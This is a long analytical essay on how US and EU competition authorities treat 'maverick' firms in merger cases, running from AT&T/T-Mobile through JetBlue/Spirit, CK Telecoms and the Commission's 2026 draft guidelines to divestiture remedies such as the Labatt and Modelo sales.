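In 2011 AT&T agreed to pay $39 billion for T-Mobile, the smallest of four national mobile carriers that together had more than 90 per cent of US connections. The Department of Justice sued in August, alleging both unilateral and coordinated effects. It argued that rivals could easily see each other's prices, that few customers had bargaining power, and that entry was difficult.

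The Department's evidence about T-Mobile came largely from documents. T-Mobile had described itself as the leading "value" challenger to the big carriers and had set a target of a 17 per cent share, but these were statements of ambition. A message from inside AT&T was more useful. In it, an employee wrote that T-Mobile was first to sell phones for a faster type of network and that AT&T had added such phones in response. This showed that T-Mobile had led a rival to change its products, though not its prices.

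AT&T responded that T-Mobile was becoming a weaker competitor because it was losing customers, lacked the radio spectrum to build a next-generation network, and had a German parent that did not want to invest more. AT&T abandoned the deal in December 2011, before a judge had ruled on either side's claims, so the case shows only what the Department was prepared to allege.

After the deal failed, AT&T gave T-Mobile cash and spectrum as compensation. In the following years, T-Mobile abolished two-year service contracts and gained market share. AT&T may still have been right in 2011 that T-Mobile was likely to decline, since the compensation itself changed the company's prospects.

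### H&R Block and TaxACT (2011)

The leading decision on what the government has to prove about a maverick concerns H&R Block's attempt to buy TaxACT. Both companies sold software that Americans used to prepare their own tax returns. Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, had 62.2 per cent of the market, H&R Block 15.6 and TaxACT 12.8. The merger would have raised the HHI by 400 points, from 4,291 to 4,691. Intuit's share alone accounted for 3,869 of the original 4,291 points, so the market was highly concentrated mainly because of a firm outside the deal. H&R Block and TaxACT would have had a combined 28 per cent, the second-lowest share among the successful challenges that Collins lists.

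TaxACT's history fitted the theory well. Tax-software companies offered free products through a partnership with the US tax authority, and TaxACT had made its free version available to every taxpayer. When Intuit proposed that the companies limit their free offers, H&R Block supported the proposal and TaxACT opposed it. After the tax authority restricted the free offers, TaxACT gave its basic product away to everyone on its own website, and the larger companies later introduced free products too.

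Judge Beryl Howell blocked the merger of H&R Block and TaxACT, but she found the debate over whether TaxACT was a "maverick" unhelpful. The government had offered no clear standard for telling a maverick from any other aggressive competitor. It sometimes pointed to TaxACT's low prices and sometimes to almost anything competitive the company had done. H&R Block and Intuit had also been aggressive and innovative at times. Howell instead considered whether TaxACT played a special role in holding prices down, and found that it did. It was the only company with a significant market share whose business relied mainly on giving away a full-featured product and selling extras cheaply.

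The government therefore had to show how TaxACT affected prices, not prove that it fit the label. The free offer was evidence that TaxACT had a continuing business reason to keep prices low, and rivals had changed their own offers in response. The judge also had a kind of evidence that the FTC had lacked in *Arch Coal*. In the dispute over the partnership, the two larger firms had tried together to restrain competition, and TaxACT had refused.

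The burden of proof also helped the government. Collins points out that once the presumption applied, Howell required the companies to show that coordination was unlikely. In a less concentrated market, the government would have had to make more of the argument itself. Howell also found that unilateral effects were likely, so the maverick's role was not the only basis for the result.

Collins (2023) still teaches that the concept is "very ill-defined", with a "know it when you see it" quality, and warns that it may depend entirely on the strategy of a firm's current managers. Howell's question only partly resolves this objection, because a vigorous competitor in an ordinary market also holds prices down. She did not have to distinguish a maverick from such a competitor, because the government had proved both kinds of harm.

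### T-Mobile and Sprint (2020)

T-Mobile was the buyer in its next major case, a 2018 agreement to merge with Sprint that would reduce the national carriers from four to three. The federal authorities allowed the deal on conditions, including a plan for Dish to become a carrier, but a group of states led by New York and California sued. States can bring such cases on their own, and still do. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) describes how twelve states sued to block the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery after the Department of Justice declined to sue.

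The states argued that three carriers of similar size would have less reason to compete and could coordinate more easily. The concentration figures were high enough to trigger the presumption against the merger. T-Mobile replied that it had disrupted the industry for years and would continue to do so with a better network. Judge Victor Marrero accepted that T-Mobile was a maverick that had pushed AT&T and Verizon into changes customers liked, and he expected the merged company to keep the strategy. T-Mobile's record as a maverick thus helped it overcome the presumption and save the merger.

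The competing economists gave the judge contradictory forecasts, and he compared judging such a case to fortune-telling. Understandably, he relied more on T-Mobile's decade of visible conduct and on the testimony of the executives responsible for it, whom he found credible. But T-Mobile built that record with a much smaller market share, and every price cut would cost the merged company more. The record also depended on its managers, a dependence that worries Collins. T-Mobile's best-known executive, John Legere, had already announced that he would leave, and his successor took over on the day the merger closed.

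The other kind of evidence concerned capacity. Sprint owned a large amount of spectrum that it had not fully used, and T-Mobile argued that the combined network could carry far more traffic at a lower cost per customer. This was the better argument, but Sprint also brought tens of millions of customers. The effect on prices therefore depended on whether capacity would grow faster than the customer base, and for how long, because the merged carrier would lose this reason to cut prices once its network was full.

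Marrero also gave weight to Sprint's poor condition and to Dish's promised entry, so T-Mobile's reputation did not decide the case alone.

### JetBlue and Spirit (2024)

Spirit Airlines sold very cheap seats and charged separately for almost everything else, including cabin bags. In 2022, JetBlue agreed to buy Spirit for $3.8 billion. JetBlue was larger and offered more comfort than Spirit, with lower fares than the biggest carriers. The Department of Justice and several states sued in March 2023. They called Spirit a disruptive competitor and alleged that the merger would make it easier for the remaining airlines to coordinate.

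Much of the evidence concerned how fares changed when Spirit entered or left a route. According to the complaint, average fares fell by 17 per cent when Spirit started flying a route, and JetBlue itself had estimated they rose by 30 per cent when Spirit stopped. JetBlue planned to remove seats from Spirit's aircraft and fly the planes as its own. It did not claim it would keep Spirit's business model, so the government did not need to calculate whether JetBlue would still want to disrupt the market.

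Judge William Young blocked JetBlue's merger with Spirit in January 2024. He accepted that a larger JetBlue might put more pressure on the four biggest airlines, and that some travellers would gain. But he found that travellers who relied on Spirit's fares would lose, and that benefits to other people on other routes did not make up for that harm. He also found that Spirit played a distinctive role in keeping prices down. He was concerned, too, that the merger would take JetBlue further from its own origins as what he called a low-cost "maverick".

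The main line of this reasoning does not depend on airlines coordinating, and the fare evidence is as ambiguous about coordination as the estimates of Southwest's effect on fares are. The decision therefore strongly supports protecting a low-price competitor, but only weakly supports the narrower theory that removing a maverick lets its rivals coordinate.

### When the maverick is weak

Triton, Sprint and Spirit were all in financial difficulty when their cases came to court. For such companies, the merging parties can raise the failing-firm defence, in which they admit that the merger might otherwise be unlawful but argue that the target would leave the market anyway. Under the 2023 guidelines, as summarised by Cravath, the target must face a grave probability of business failure, have little or no prospect of reorganising, and have no other available purchaser. Losses, falling sales and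 even bankruptcy are not enough on their own.

The agencies apply the last condition strictly. Fairfield Medical Center, an Ohio hospital that lost more than $37 million on its operations in 2025, agreed to join OhioHealth, a local competitor. FTC staff pressed Fairfield to search more widely, and it joined a hospital group from outside its area instead. Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) reports that the FTC's leaders then warned that financial distress "is not a blank check". They expect a seller to approach a full set of buyers, give them enough time and equal information, deal in good faith, and seriously consider offers that raise no competitive concern.

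Companies that cannot meet the failing-firm test often argue instead that the target's past market share overstates its future strength. Lawyers call this the weakened-competitor or "flailing firm" argument, and it goes back to *General Dynamics*. Bates rejected the full failing-firm defence for Triton but accepted that its high costs and limited prospects made it a less important competitor than its share suggested. Marrero concluded that Sprint would probably stop competing as a truly national carrier. JetBlue and Spirit did not claim that Spirit met the failing-firm test, and Young compared the merger with a future in which Spirit kept flying independently. Frontier, another very low-fare airline, had agreed to merge with Spirit in 2022 before JetBlue outbid it, so JetBlue and Spirit would have had trouble proving that there was no other buyer.

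A maverick's weakness reduces the harm from buying it but seldom eliminates that harm. Suppose a maverick saves customers $100 million a year, and an official looks five years ahead. If the firm would certainly survive, a merger that ends the savings at once costs customers $500 million. If there is an even chance that the firm would close after two years, the expected cost is half of $200 million plus half of $500 million, or $350 million. Even if closure after two years were certain, customers would lose $200 million. Weakness can still be enough to justify the merger if the buyer would keep using aircraft or mines that would otherwise leave the market.

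A struggling maverick can be more disruptive than a healthy one for as long as it can pay for the capacity to serve new customers, because a firm that may not exist next year has little reason to protect next year's profits. Suppose its discount factor would normally be 0.95 and it has a 40 per cent chance of failing in each period. By the formula of Ivaldi and colleagues, it behaves as though the factor were 0.57 and needs 43 per cent of the market, rather than 5 per cent, before it will coordinate. Officials should therefore assess the firm's incentive to undercut separately from its ability to do so.

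### What happened to Spirit

JetBlue and Spirit ended their agreement in March 2024, after JetBlue had begun an appeal. Spirit filed for bankruptcy protection that November, emerged in March 2025, and filed again in August 2025. It stopped flying on 2 May 2026 after failing to secure the money it needed to continue (Blakeley, 2026, *Spirit Airlines Shuts Down After Rescue Funding Fails*). Three days later a bankruptcy judge approved its plan to sell everything. *Spirit Airlines has stopped flying. Here's what happens next* (WTOP News, 2026) puts the airline's workforce at about 17,000 and its fleet at 114 aircraft, most of them leased.

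Many people blame the judgment for Spirit Airlines' failure. The headline of Brownell (2026), *Joe Biden And Donald Trump Crushed Spirit Airlines In Rare Bipartisan Effort*, blames both the Biden administration, which opposed the merger, and the Trump administration, which reportedly wanted 90 per cent of the airline in return for a $500 million loan. Reason's *How both Biden and Trump helped kill Spirit Airlines* (2026) also faults the government but finds no single factor wholly responsible.

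Other causes of Spirit's collapse arose after the 2023 trial, when nobody there could have known of them. Spirit's lawyer told the bankruptcy court that fuel prices had risen after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, adding about $100 million to the airline's costs in March and April 2026 alone. Lawyers at the firm Cleary argue in Law360's *How Spirit's 1st Bankruptcy Sowed The Seeds Of Its Collapse* that the first reorganisation left the business largely unchanged, and that this may have led to the second.

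The collapse shows that an independent Spirit was less durable than the court assumed. Spirit kept competing for about 27 months, much of that time in bankruptcy proceedings. If the court had known this, it would have had reason to estimate less harm from the merger, as in the example of the firm that closes after two years.

Merging with JetBlue would not necessarily have kept a maverick in the market. JetBlue meant to convert Spirit's aircraft to its own service, so Spirit's kind of fare would have gone with or without the merger. The merger might have preserved the jobs and aircraft and left a stronger fifth airline, but even that is uncertain, since JetBlue lost money in 2023 and 2024 and would have had to borrow heavily to pay for the deal. A merger with Frontier might have kept more of Spirit's low-fare model than either outcome, and the judgment against the JetBlue deal did not prevent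 one.

Spirit's disappearance may eventually provide better evidence of its influence than the trial did. Its lawyer told the court that some passengers may now be "priced out" of certain routes, the same harm the government had predicted from the merger. But he was speaking for the airline, and higher fuel prices were putting upward pressure on fares at every airline. To isolate Spirit's effect, a researcher would have to compare fares on the routes it left with fares on similar routes it had never flown.

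## Proving the case in the European Union

The European Commission reviews the largest mergers that affect the European Union, and it can block one without a court order. Companies can challenge its decision in the General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, but most deals collapse long before the judges rule. The judgments still matter because they determine what the Commission has to prove in later cases.

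### The legal test and the Airtours conditions

Under the EU Merger Regulation, the Commission asks whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition, "in particular" by creating or strengthening a dominant position. If so, the companies may offer to change the deal. If they offer no adequate remedy, the Commission may prohibit the merger (European Commission, 2026).

Until 2004 the Commission had to show dominance. It could do so by arguing that several firms would be dominant together because they would coordinate, which lawyers call collective dominance. But the old test arguably didn't cover a merger of the second- and third-largest firms if the merged firm raised prices without coordinating with anyone and was still smaller than the market leader. The current test was meant to close this gap.

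The leading judgment on coordination comes from the period before the change. In 1999 the Commission stopped Airtours, a British tour operator, from buying its rival First Choice. The deal would have left three large sellers of short-haul package holidays, and the Commission feared that they would all hold back the number of holidays they put on sale. In 2002 the court now called the General Court annulled the decision. It held that tacit coordination can last only under three conditions:

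- Each firm can find out, quickly and precisely enough, whether the others are keeping to the common conduct.
- Each firm has a lasting reason not to depart from it, because the others would respond.
- Outsiders, meaning other competitors, possible entrants and customers, cannot undo the results.

The Commission had failed to prove any of them. Tour operators planned their capacity many months ahead through a long series of separate decisions, so they could not easily tell whether a rival was expanding. Many smaller operators could also have offered more holidays if the large ones had limited theirs.

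A maverick can defeat either of the last two conditions. In the three-seller market, the 10 per cent seller has no lasting reason to keep to a high price. If the two large sellers try to coordinate without it, it can take their customers as an outsider, provided it has the capacity. To show that a merger removes a maverick, the Commission has to explain which condition fails today and why it would hold after the merger. It also has to prove the first condition separately, since a firm's unwillingness to coordinate does not show that its rivals could monitor one another. The FTC's case over Triton's coal mines had this weakness.

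In *Impala*, a 2008 case about the recorded-music businesses of Sony and Bertelsmann, the Court of Justice warned against checking the conditions mechanically, one at a time. It wanted the Commission to consider how the supposed coordination would work as a whole. Ordover asks something similar of an authority, and this approach makes it harder to win a case by listing market features.

### Two terms in the 2004 guidelines

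The Commission's 2004 guidelines on horizontal mergers (mergers between competitors) use "maverick" in two places. One is paragraph 20, which sets out a screen based on the HHI. In a market with an index above 2,000, the Commission is unlikely to object to a merger that raises the index by less than 150 points. If a firm with 20 per cent of the market buys one with 3 per cent, the index rises by 120 points, so the deal would normally pass. But the Commission does not rely on this screen if one of the merging firms is a maverick that is highly likely to disrupt coordination. The Commission must still prove its case against such a merger, because the loss of the screen does not create a presumption of harm.

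Paragraph 42, in the chapter on coordinated effects, defines a maverick as a firm that either has a history of preventing or disrupting coordination, for example by not following price increases, or has characteristics that give it an incentive to prefer different strategic choices from those of its coordinating competitors. Because either is enough, the Commission can rely on a firm's characteristics even if the firm has never disrupted coordination.

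Paragraphs 37 and 38, in the chapter on non-coordinated effects, use another term, "important competitive force", for a firm with more influence on competition than its market share or similar measures suggest. The guidelines' examples are a recent entrant that others expect to become a serious rival and a small firm with promising products in development.

If A's owner buys E in the petrol town, the choice of term affects what the official has to prove. If she calls E a maverick, she has to show that B, C and D would keep their prices up, that they could see one another's cuts, and that they would have reason not to undercut. If she calls E an important competitive force, she doesn't have to show any of this, but she has to show that A's owner would gain by raising his own prices even if the others did not coordinate. Few of A's customers regard E as their next choice, so the second case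 might fail even if the first succeeds.

### T-Mobile Austria and tele.ring (2006)

The Commission blurred this distinction soon after the new test came into force. T-Mobile, the second-largest mobile operator in Austria, wanted to buy tele.ring, the fourth-largest. Mobilkom, the former state monopoly, would still have been larger than the merged company. Another operator, ONE, had a nationwide network, and Hutchison's subsidiary H3G had recently entered with a third-generation (3G) network that covered only part of the country.

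The Commission's main concern was that prices would rise even if the remaining firms did not coordinate. It relied first on tele.ring's growth. As Bromfield and Olczak quote the decision, market shares over three years showed that tele.ring was "the only company to play such an active role". Data on customers who changed operator but kept their phone number supported this, since more than half had gone to tele.ring. By comparison, if a firm with 40 per cent of the market loses 100 customers and they spread among its rivals in proportion to size, a rival with 15 per cent of the market gets 25 of them. A rival that gets more than 50 is a far more important competitor than its share suggests.

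The Commission also explained that tele.ring charged so little because it had a nationwide network to fill and few existing customers. Suppose an operator has a million customers who each pay €30 a month and cost it €10 to serve. It cuts the price to €27 for everyone and wins 200,000 new customers. It earns €3.4 million a month from the new customers and gives up €3 million from the existing ones, so the cut raises its profit. An operator with 3.5 million customers would give up €10.5 million to win the same number of new customers, so it would keep its price at €30. T-Mobile's purchase would transfer tele.ring's network to an owner in the larger operator's position. The Commission expected tele.ring to disappear as a separate competitor, and thought that neither ONE nor H3G could replace it quickly.

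The same facts would make tele.ring reluctant to coordinate. However, the calculation above does not depend on firms sharing a common price or fearing retaliation. An official can use evidence about a firm's customer base and capacity under either theory, but that evidence proves only that the firm has a reason to cut prices. To prove a coordinated effect, she would still have to show that the Airtours conditions are met.

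The Commission also considered a coordinated effect, again relying on tele.ring's role as a maverick. It said it could not rule one out, but did not reach a conclusion because T-Mobile offered to transfer radio frequencies and transmitter sites to smaller competitors, mainly H3G. The Commission approved the merger on those terms. It expected H3G to price as aggressively as tele.ring had, because the two had similar incentives.

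The consultancy Charles River Associates called this "the first gap case" because T-Mobile would not have become the market leader. It complained, in a memo that Bromfield and Olczak quote, that the term "maverick" added nothing, since an economist predicting unilateral effects has to model a low-price firm accurately whatever the firm is called.

Bromfield and Olczak partly defend the Commission. Economists who simulate a merger usually assume that the merged company keeps both firms' products unchanged and only sets their prices jointly. But the buyer of a maverick may withdraw its cheap tariffs or close its brand, and the simulation would miss much of that harm. Evidence that the target has an unusual business model gives the Commission grounds to expect such changes. That is a sensible use of the evidence, though the term "important competitive force" would have described tele.ring just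 as well without suggesting that firms were coordinating.

### How often the Commission finds a maverick

To see whether tele.ring was an exception, Bromfield and Olczak searched Commission decisions from 2000 to 2013. They left out the mergers that the Commission had cleared quickly without conditions, which were over 90 per cent of the total, and a handful with no English text. That left 274 cases. The word "maverick" played a part in 22 of them, or 8 per cent. The possible maverick was one of the merging firms in 13 of these cases and a firm outside the merger in the other nine.

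The Commission established that a maverick existed in only five cases. All five came after the 2004 reform.

| Merger | Maverick | Harm the Commission linked to the maverick |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile Austria/tele.ring (2006) | tele.ring, the target | Mainly unilateral, possibly coordinated |
| Linde/BOC (2006) | Linde, the buyer | Coordinated |
| StatoilHydro/ConocoPhillips (2008) | JET, the target's petrol stations in Sweden | Unilateral |
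| Oracle/Sun Microsystems (2010) | Sun's database business | Unilateral |
| T-Mobile/Orange (2010) | 3UK, outside the merger | Exclusion of the maverick |

Only Linde/BOC used the concept purely as the guidelines define it. In the Oracle case, the buyer objected that the Commission had shown neither a dominant position nor close competition between the two companies. The Commission answered that the new test no longer required dominance and that close competition was just one relevant factor. Bromfield and Olczak can't see what the word "maverick" added in the Swedish petrol case, because the Commission made an ordinary argument about the loss of an independent discounter.

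In the British T-Mobile/Orange merger, the maverick was an outside firm, the operator 3UK. It shared a network with T-Mobile, and the Commission feared that the merged company would end the arrangement or let its quality decline. An outside maverick usually makes a merger safer, but the merged company could have weakened 3UK because 3UK depended on it for the shared network. Levenstein and Suslow noted this kind of dependence in connection with the US guidelines.

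All four cases in which the Commission established that a merging firm was a maverick ended in remedies. It intervened in two of the nine cases where it considered the possibility but did not establish it. This is only weak evidence that the finding decided the outcome, because the numbers are small and officials may look harder for a maverick in a merger that already worries them. None of the 22 cases ended in a prohibition.

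Before 2004, every case in the sample that considered a maverick did so under coordinated effects. The shift to unilateral effects is therefore real, but five findings are too few to show how general it was. Searching for the word "maverick" also misses cases in which the Commission made the same argument about an "important competitive force". The most significant of those came after the period that Bromfield and Olczak studied.

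### CK Telecoms: Three's attempt to buy O2

In 2015 Hutchison agreed to buy O2 from Telefónica. Hutchison already owned the British operator, now trading as Three, that the Commission had called a maverick five years earlier. The deal would have reduced the number of mobile network operators in Britain from four to three, and the merged company would have been the largest. The case is called *CK Telecoms* after the Hutchison subsidiary that was to buy O2.

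The Commission prohibited the deal in May 2016. It raised three objections, and all of them concerned unilateral effects:

- **Retail prices.** Three and O2 competed closely, and Three was an important competitive force that won a larger share of new customers than of existing ones.
- **Networks.** Three shared a network with EE, and O2 shared one with Vodafone. The merged company would have been a partner in both and could have delayed or weakened its rivals' investment.
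- **Wholesale access.** Companies that sell mobile services without a network of their own would have had fewer operators to buy from.

The Commission made no claim that the three remaining operators would coordinate. It did not have to meet the Airtours conditions.

The General Court annulled the prohibition in May 2020 and set a demanding standard for an "important competitive force": the firm had to stand out from its competitors in its impact on competition. The judges looked for evidence that Three priced particularly aggressively and forced the other operators to align their prices with its own, and did not find it in the decision. Every operator in a market of four exerts some pressure on the rest, and the judges worried that if this were enough, the Commission could apply the label to any of them and treat almost any merger in a concentrated market as harmful. They also required the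 Commission to prove its case to a "strong probability".

This standard resembled the economic idea of a maverick and required more than rapid growth. Northwest Airlines would have met it, since other airlines reversed their fare increases when Northwest refused to follow.

The Court of Justice set the judgment aside on 13 July 2023. It held that the Commission need only show that a significant impediment to competition is more likely than not. It also relied on the wording of paragraph 37, under which an important competitive force must have more influence on competition than its share or similar measures suggest. The firm doesn't have to stand out for especially aggressive pricing, and it may compete on something other than price, such as quality or innovation.

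I think the Court was right about the law. Nothing in the Merger Regulation limits protection to price-cutters, and a firm that leads on network quality can matter just as much to customers. But I think the General Court was also right to see a danger, because "more influence than its share suggests" is an easy test to meet. In a market of four operators, at least one will usually be winning customers faster than its existing share implies. Meeting the test is therefore only weak evidence that a merger would be harmful. The Commission still has to prove that prices would probably rise or that quality or investment would fall, and it needs evidence about where customers would go and what the merged company would gain.

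The Court sent the case back to the General Court to decide the remaining arguments. By then, the original deal was long over. O2 had combined with Virgin Media in 2021. Three merged with Vodafone's British business in 2025, after the United Kingdom had left the EU and the British competition authority had approved the merger with conditions.

The 2023 judgment largely explains why the Commission has little need to call a firm a maverick. If it can measure how many customers a firm takes from its merger partner, it can argue that the firm is an important competitive force and prove a unilateral effect. It needs the narrower concept of a maverick when the merging firms are not close competitors but one of them keeps everyone else's prices down. Someone used to thinking in terms of unilateral effects is likely to miss these cases.

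### The April 2026 draft

The Commission began replacing its merger guidelines in 2025. On 30 April 2026 it published a draft, *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers*, that would replace both the 2004 guidelines and the 2008 guidelines on mergers between firms that do not compete directly. The draft carries a warning that the Commission has not adopted or endorsed it. Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* notes that the underlying legal test remains the same.

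By 4 December 2026 the Commission had still not adopted the final version. ABC Color's *Bruselas "afina" la versión final de las normas* (2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, told a committee of the European Parliament that the Commission would adopt it before the end of the year, probably within days. Sofokleousin.gr's *Πράσινο φως σε μεγάλες συγχωνεύσεις στην ΕΕ* (2026) predicted adoption early the following week. The changes Ribera described were mainly clarifications, including on innovation. She had earlier promised more detail on how environmental resilience could help a deal win approval, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. She did not mention mavericks or coordination in either account.

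The delay may make less practical difference than it seems. A&O Shearman's *EU merger control reimagined* (2026) advises companies that the Commission plans to apply the core of the draft before adopting it. Once the guidelines are in force, the Commission can't depart from them without justification.

The business group ERT (2026) reproduced the draft with its own comments. The draft's chapter on coordination lists "Elimination of a maverick" among eleven factors that help firms to reach an understanding. The definition is almost the same as in 2004 and still covers firms with either a history of disruption or characteristics that would lead to it. The Commission cites its 2016 decision on Hutchison's joint venture with Wind in Italy. The Commission doesn't rank the factors, so the loss of a maverick has less formal weight than in the 2023 US guidelines, which list it among three primary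 factors.

The Commission's draft also keeps the Airtours conditions but describes several of them in a way that makes them easier to meet. The Commission would focus on whether a merger creates an environment "conducive to coordination" rather than on predicting that coordination will occur. This is understandable, since nobody can predict exactly when firms will coordinate or at what price. But the Court of Justice requires proof that harm is more likely than not, and showing that a merger makes coordination easier does not meet that standard if coordination was very unlikely to begin with.

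**Unequal firms.** Firms can coordinate more easily when their costs, capacities and market positions are similar, but the Commission now stresses that unequal firms can coordinate too, by following a leader or sharing out the market. Some firms can also stay out. In the beer industry, for example, ABI led and MillerCoors followed, while the importers did not take part. The Commission adds that a fringe of small firms may not reduce the risk of coordination. This makes some mergers easier to oppose, but it also makes it harder to prove that a firm is a maverick, because if the large firms could coordinate without the small ones, the Commission has to explain why they could not ignore the alleged maverick. In the three-seller market, that depended on whether the small firm could supply more than 50 units.

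The Commission calls following a price leader one of the easiest ways to reach an understanding, and says that firms then have less need to exchange information. That is true at the start, because a public price increase shows everyone what the leader wants. It is less convincing afterwards because, as Harrington argued about accommodating conduct, a leader that can't see secret discounts doesn't know whether its rivals have followed. An official who relies on price leadership should still have to show that the leader could find out.

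**Lighter punishment.** According to the draft, the prospect of a return to normal competition is enough to deter cheating in most cases. The Commission would not need to prove that anyone had threatened or carried out a punishment. The judges in *Airtours* had already accepted that the Commission need not identify a particular, severe form of retaliation, so the change is smaller than it may seem. The draft's approach also matches the usual form of the incentive constraint.

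But the threat of a return to competition is often too weak to deter a maverick. A seller with much lower costs than its rivals, for example, still makes money during a price war. The Commission can't assume that this threat deters every firm and also claim that a low-cost firm was refusing to coordinate. It has to calculate how a return to competition would affect that firm before and after the merger.

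**AI and pricing software.** The Commission says large datasets, AI and pricing algorithms can help firms monitor or forecast one another's prices and strategies, even in markets that are not transparent. It adds that coordination may be easier if competitors use the same outside provider to set their prices. This is plausible, because software that helps rivals notice price cuts sooner could lead a maverick to join in coordination even if its costs and owner stay the same. A merger between two of its rivals could have the same effect.

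If every firm already uses such software, however, the merger does not make the market easier to monitor, so the Commission would have to show what the merger adds. It could show, for example, that the target was the only large seller not using its rivals' pricing provider and would have to start using it after the merger. The draft doesn't establish how often algorithms learn to coordinate. Experiments with the algorithms can test that more directly.

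The Commission is preparing to use the same argument outside merger control. On 3 September 2026 it adopted guidelines on the abuse of a dominant position, which Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits. Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abusive Exclusionary Conduct* quotes a footnote in which the Commission expects algorithms to lead to more findings of collective dominance, because they can help firms to coordinate "also in more complex environments". If this works, merger control would no longer be almost the only safeguard against tacit coordination in Europe. But Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abuse Of Dominance* reports that the Commission admits it has seldom enforced Article 102 in this area, so approving a doubtful merger in the hope of dealing with coordination later would be unwise.

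### How much proof critics want

The draft also gives the Commission more room in unilateral effects cases. Debevoise's *EU Publishes New Draft Merger Guidelines* (2026) notes that a firm without a significant market share could be an important competitive force, particularly where innovation matters. Relevant factors could include its research spending, its business model, its incentive to expand and a high valuation by the buyer. The valuation is ambiguous, since a buyer may pay a lot because it expects higher prices after the merger or because the target has a good product that the buyer can sell to more people.

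In *The Commission's proposed merger guidelines* (2026), Baker McKenzie describes much of the draft as a useful statement of existing practice and case law, including *CK Telecoms*, but warns that the overall framework is broader and more discretionary. The courts may not restrain that discretion much. A lawyer at Linklaters told Sofokleousin.gr that judges review the Commission's economic assessments only to a limited extent.

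The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre often sceptical of antitrust intervention, wants concentration figures and similar indicators to remain "soft screens". It also argues that the Commission should need at least as much evidence for speculative long-term harm as companies need for the benefits they claim. In a maverick case, the Commission would then have to prove that the target had disrupted coordination, instead of inferring this from its size, costs or reputation.

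That is a good rule for markets with visible prices and a history of failed price increases, such as American airlines. If a supposed maverick has had many chances to disrupt a price increase and rivals have never changed course in response, the Commission should usually drop the claim. But if the rule were absolute, it would protect mergers in markets where nobody has tried to coordinate because everyone knew the maverick would refuse. In those markets, the Commission should at least have to work out the firm's incentives before and after the merger.

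## Choosing a remedy that keeps or replaces the maverick

An authority that can prove its case against a merger can block it, allow it if the companies sell the maverick's business to another firm, or help a new firm take the maverick's place. Any of these remedies may leave the market with as many firms as before, but it will prevent coordination only if at least one of those firms still gains by refusing to coordinate.

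Blocking the merger keeps the maverick's assets and incentives together, so the official has the least to predict. The benefit lasts only as long as the maverick does, which for Spirit was about 27 months. The other two choices preserve any benefits the merger has elsewhere, but the official has to predict the behaviour of a firm that doesn't yet exist in that form.

Merging companies may also offer conduct remedies, which are promises about how they will behave. In the petrol town, A's owner could buy E and promise to keep its price three cents below A's. E would still look like a discounter, but its price would rise whenever A's did. Authorities generally prefer structural remedies, which transfer businesses or assets to another owner. In slides for the American Antitrust Institute (2018), Kwoka notes that the United States has traditionally shared this preference, although the Justice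 Department endorsed wider use of conduct remedies in 2011. He also asks what to do when the assets for sale seem too weak to make an effective competitor, and describes recent attempts to combine them with another business.

### When a divestiture makes coordination easier

Selling part of a merged firm (a divestiture) usually reduces unilateral effects, because the firm keeps fewer of the customers who would leave after a price increase. But the sale can also make coordination easier.

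In the three-seller market, the two 45 per cent sellers merged and the price stayed at 4, because the remaining 10 per cent seller would coordinate only if it had at least 20 per cent of the market. If the authority makes the merged firm sell the small one a business with 15 per cent of the market, the shares become 75 and 25 per cent, and the HHI falls from 8,200 to 6,250. But the small firm now earns 750 by coordinating and only 600 by undercutting, so it coordinates and the price rises to 10. If a newcomer buys the business instead, the shares are 75, 15 and 10 per cent. Both small firms then refuse to coordinate, and the price stays at 4.

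If the small firms can't serve the whole market, the merged firm can raise its price on its own, and the divestiture may do more good than harm. Daubenspeck and colleagues warn more generally that a divestiture can increase the risk of coordination if it makes firms more alike or otherwise changes their incentive constraints.

*Can Merger Remedies Cause More Harm than Good?* (Delaprez, 2025) examines a possible real case from the American beer industry. When InBev bought Anheuser-Busch in 2008 to form ABI, the Justice Department required it to sell its Labatt brand because of concerns about Buffalo, Rochester and Syracuse, where Labatt sold well. An investment firm bought the brand and combined it with a small Rochester brewer in a new company. If ABI had kept Labatt, it would have had about 45 per cent of grocery-store beer sales in those cities. The remedy instead left three large sellers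 of almost equal size, with ABI at about 24 per cent, the new company at 23 per cent and MillerCoors at 22 per cent.

Delaprez found that Labatt's price rose by up to 6 per cent after the sale, relative to rival beers in places where Labatt wasn't sold. A brand's price would normally fall after such a sale, because the new owner has fewer other beers that could lose sales to it. He then estimated how much weight brewers gave to one another's profits when they set prices, on a scale from 0 (ordinary competition) to 1 (a cartel). His estimate was 0.34 between ABI and MillerCoors, and 0.65 between either of them and Labatt's new owner.

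In his simulations, the mergers without the Labatt sale reduce consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay, by 6.40 per cent. Selling Labatt to an owner that competes independently reduces the loss to 6.16 per cent. If the sale is followed by the coordination he estimated, the loss is 6.48 per cent, slightly more than without the sale.

The difference between 6.40 and 6.48 is too small to support a policy of leaving such mergers alone. The finding that coordination cancelled most or all of the remedy's benefit matters more, but it depends on assuming that the brewers did not coordinate at all before the mergers. Miller and colleagues estimated that they did. Delaprez also acknowledges that nobody has proved coordination in this case.

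He also simulated selling Labatt to four other brewers. All four sales hurt beer buyers more than the actual one, and a sale to Constellation, the importer of Corona, hurt them most, with a loss of about 13 per cent. But he assumed that any buyer of Labatt would begin to coordinate as much as the actual buyer did. The simulation therefore measures the harm if a large independent brewer joins the coordinating group, but not how likely it is to join after buying Labatt.

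### Modelo's US business goes to Constellation

Constellation became the buyer in a much larger remedy in 2013, when ABI wanted to take over Modelo. Constellation already owned half of Crown Imports, the joint venture that sold Modelo's beers in the United States. Under ABI's first plan, Constellation would have bought the other half for $1.85 billion, according to Beverage Industry's *AB InBev, Constellation Brands respond to DOJ lawsuit* (2013). But ABI would have owned the breweries, so Constellation would have depended on its largest rival for its supply of Modelo's beers. The Justice Department sued to stop the takeover.

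Constellation was also an odd successor to a maverick. According to the trade magazine Brauwelt, Constellation had pressed to follow ABI's price leadership while Modelo wanted to gain market share by charging less, and Modelo sued Constellation over the dispute in December 2009. If Constellation had bought only the rest of Crown, it could have adopted the pricing policy Modelo had resisted.

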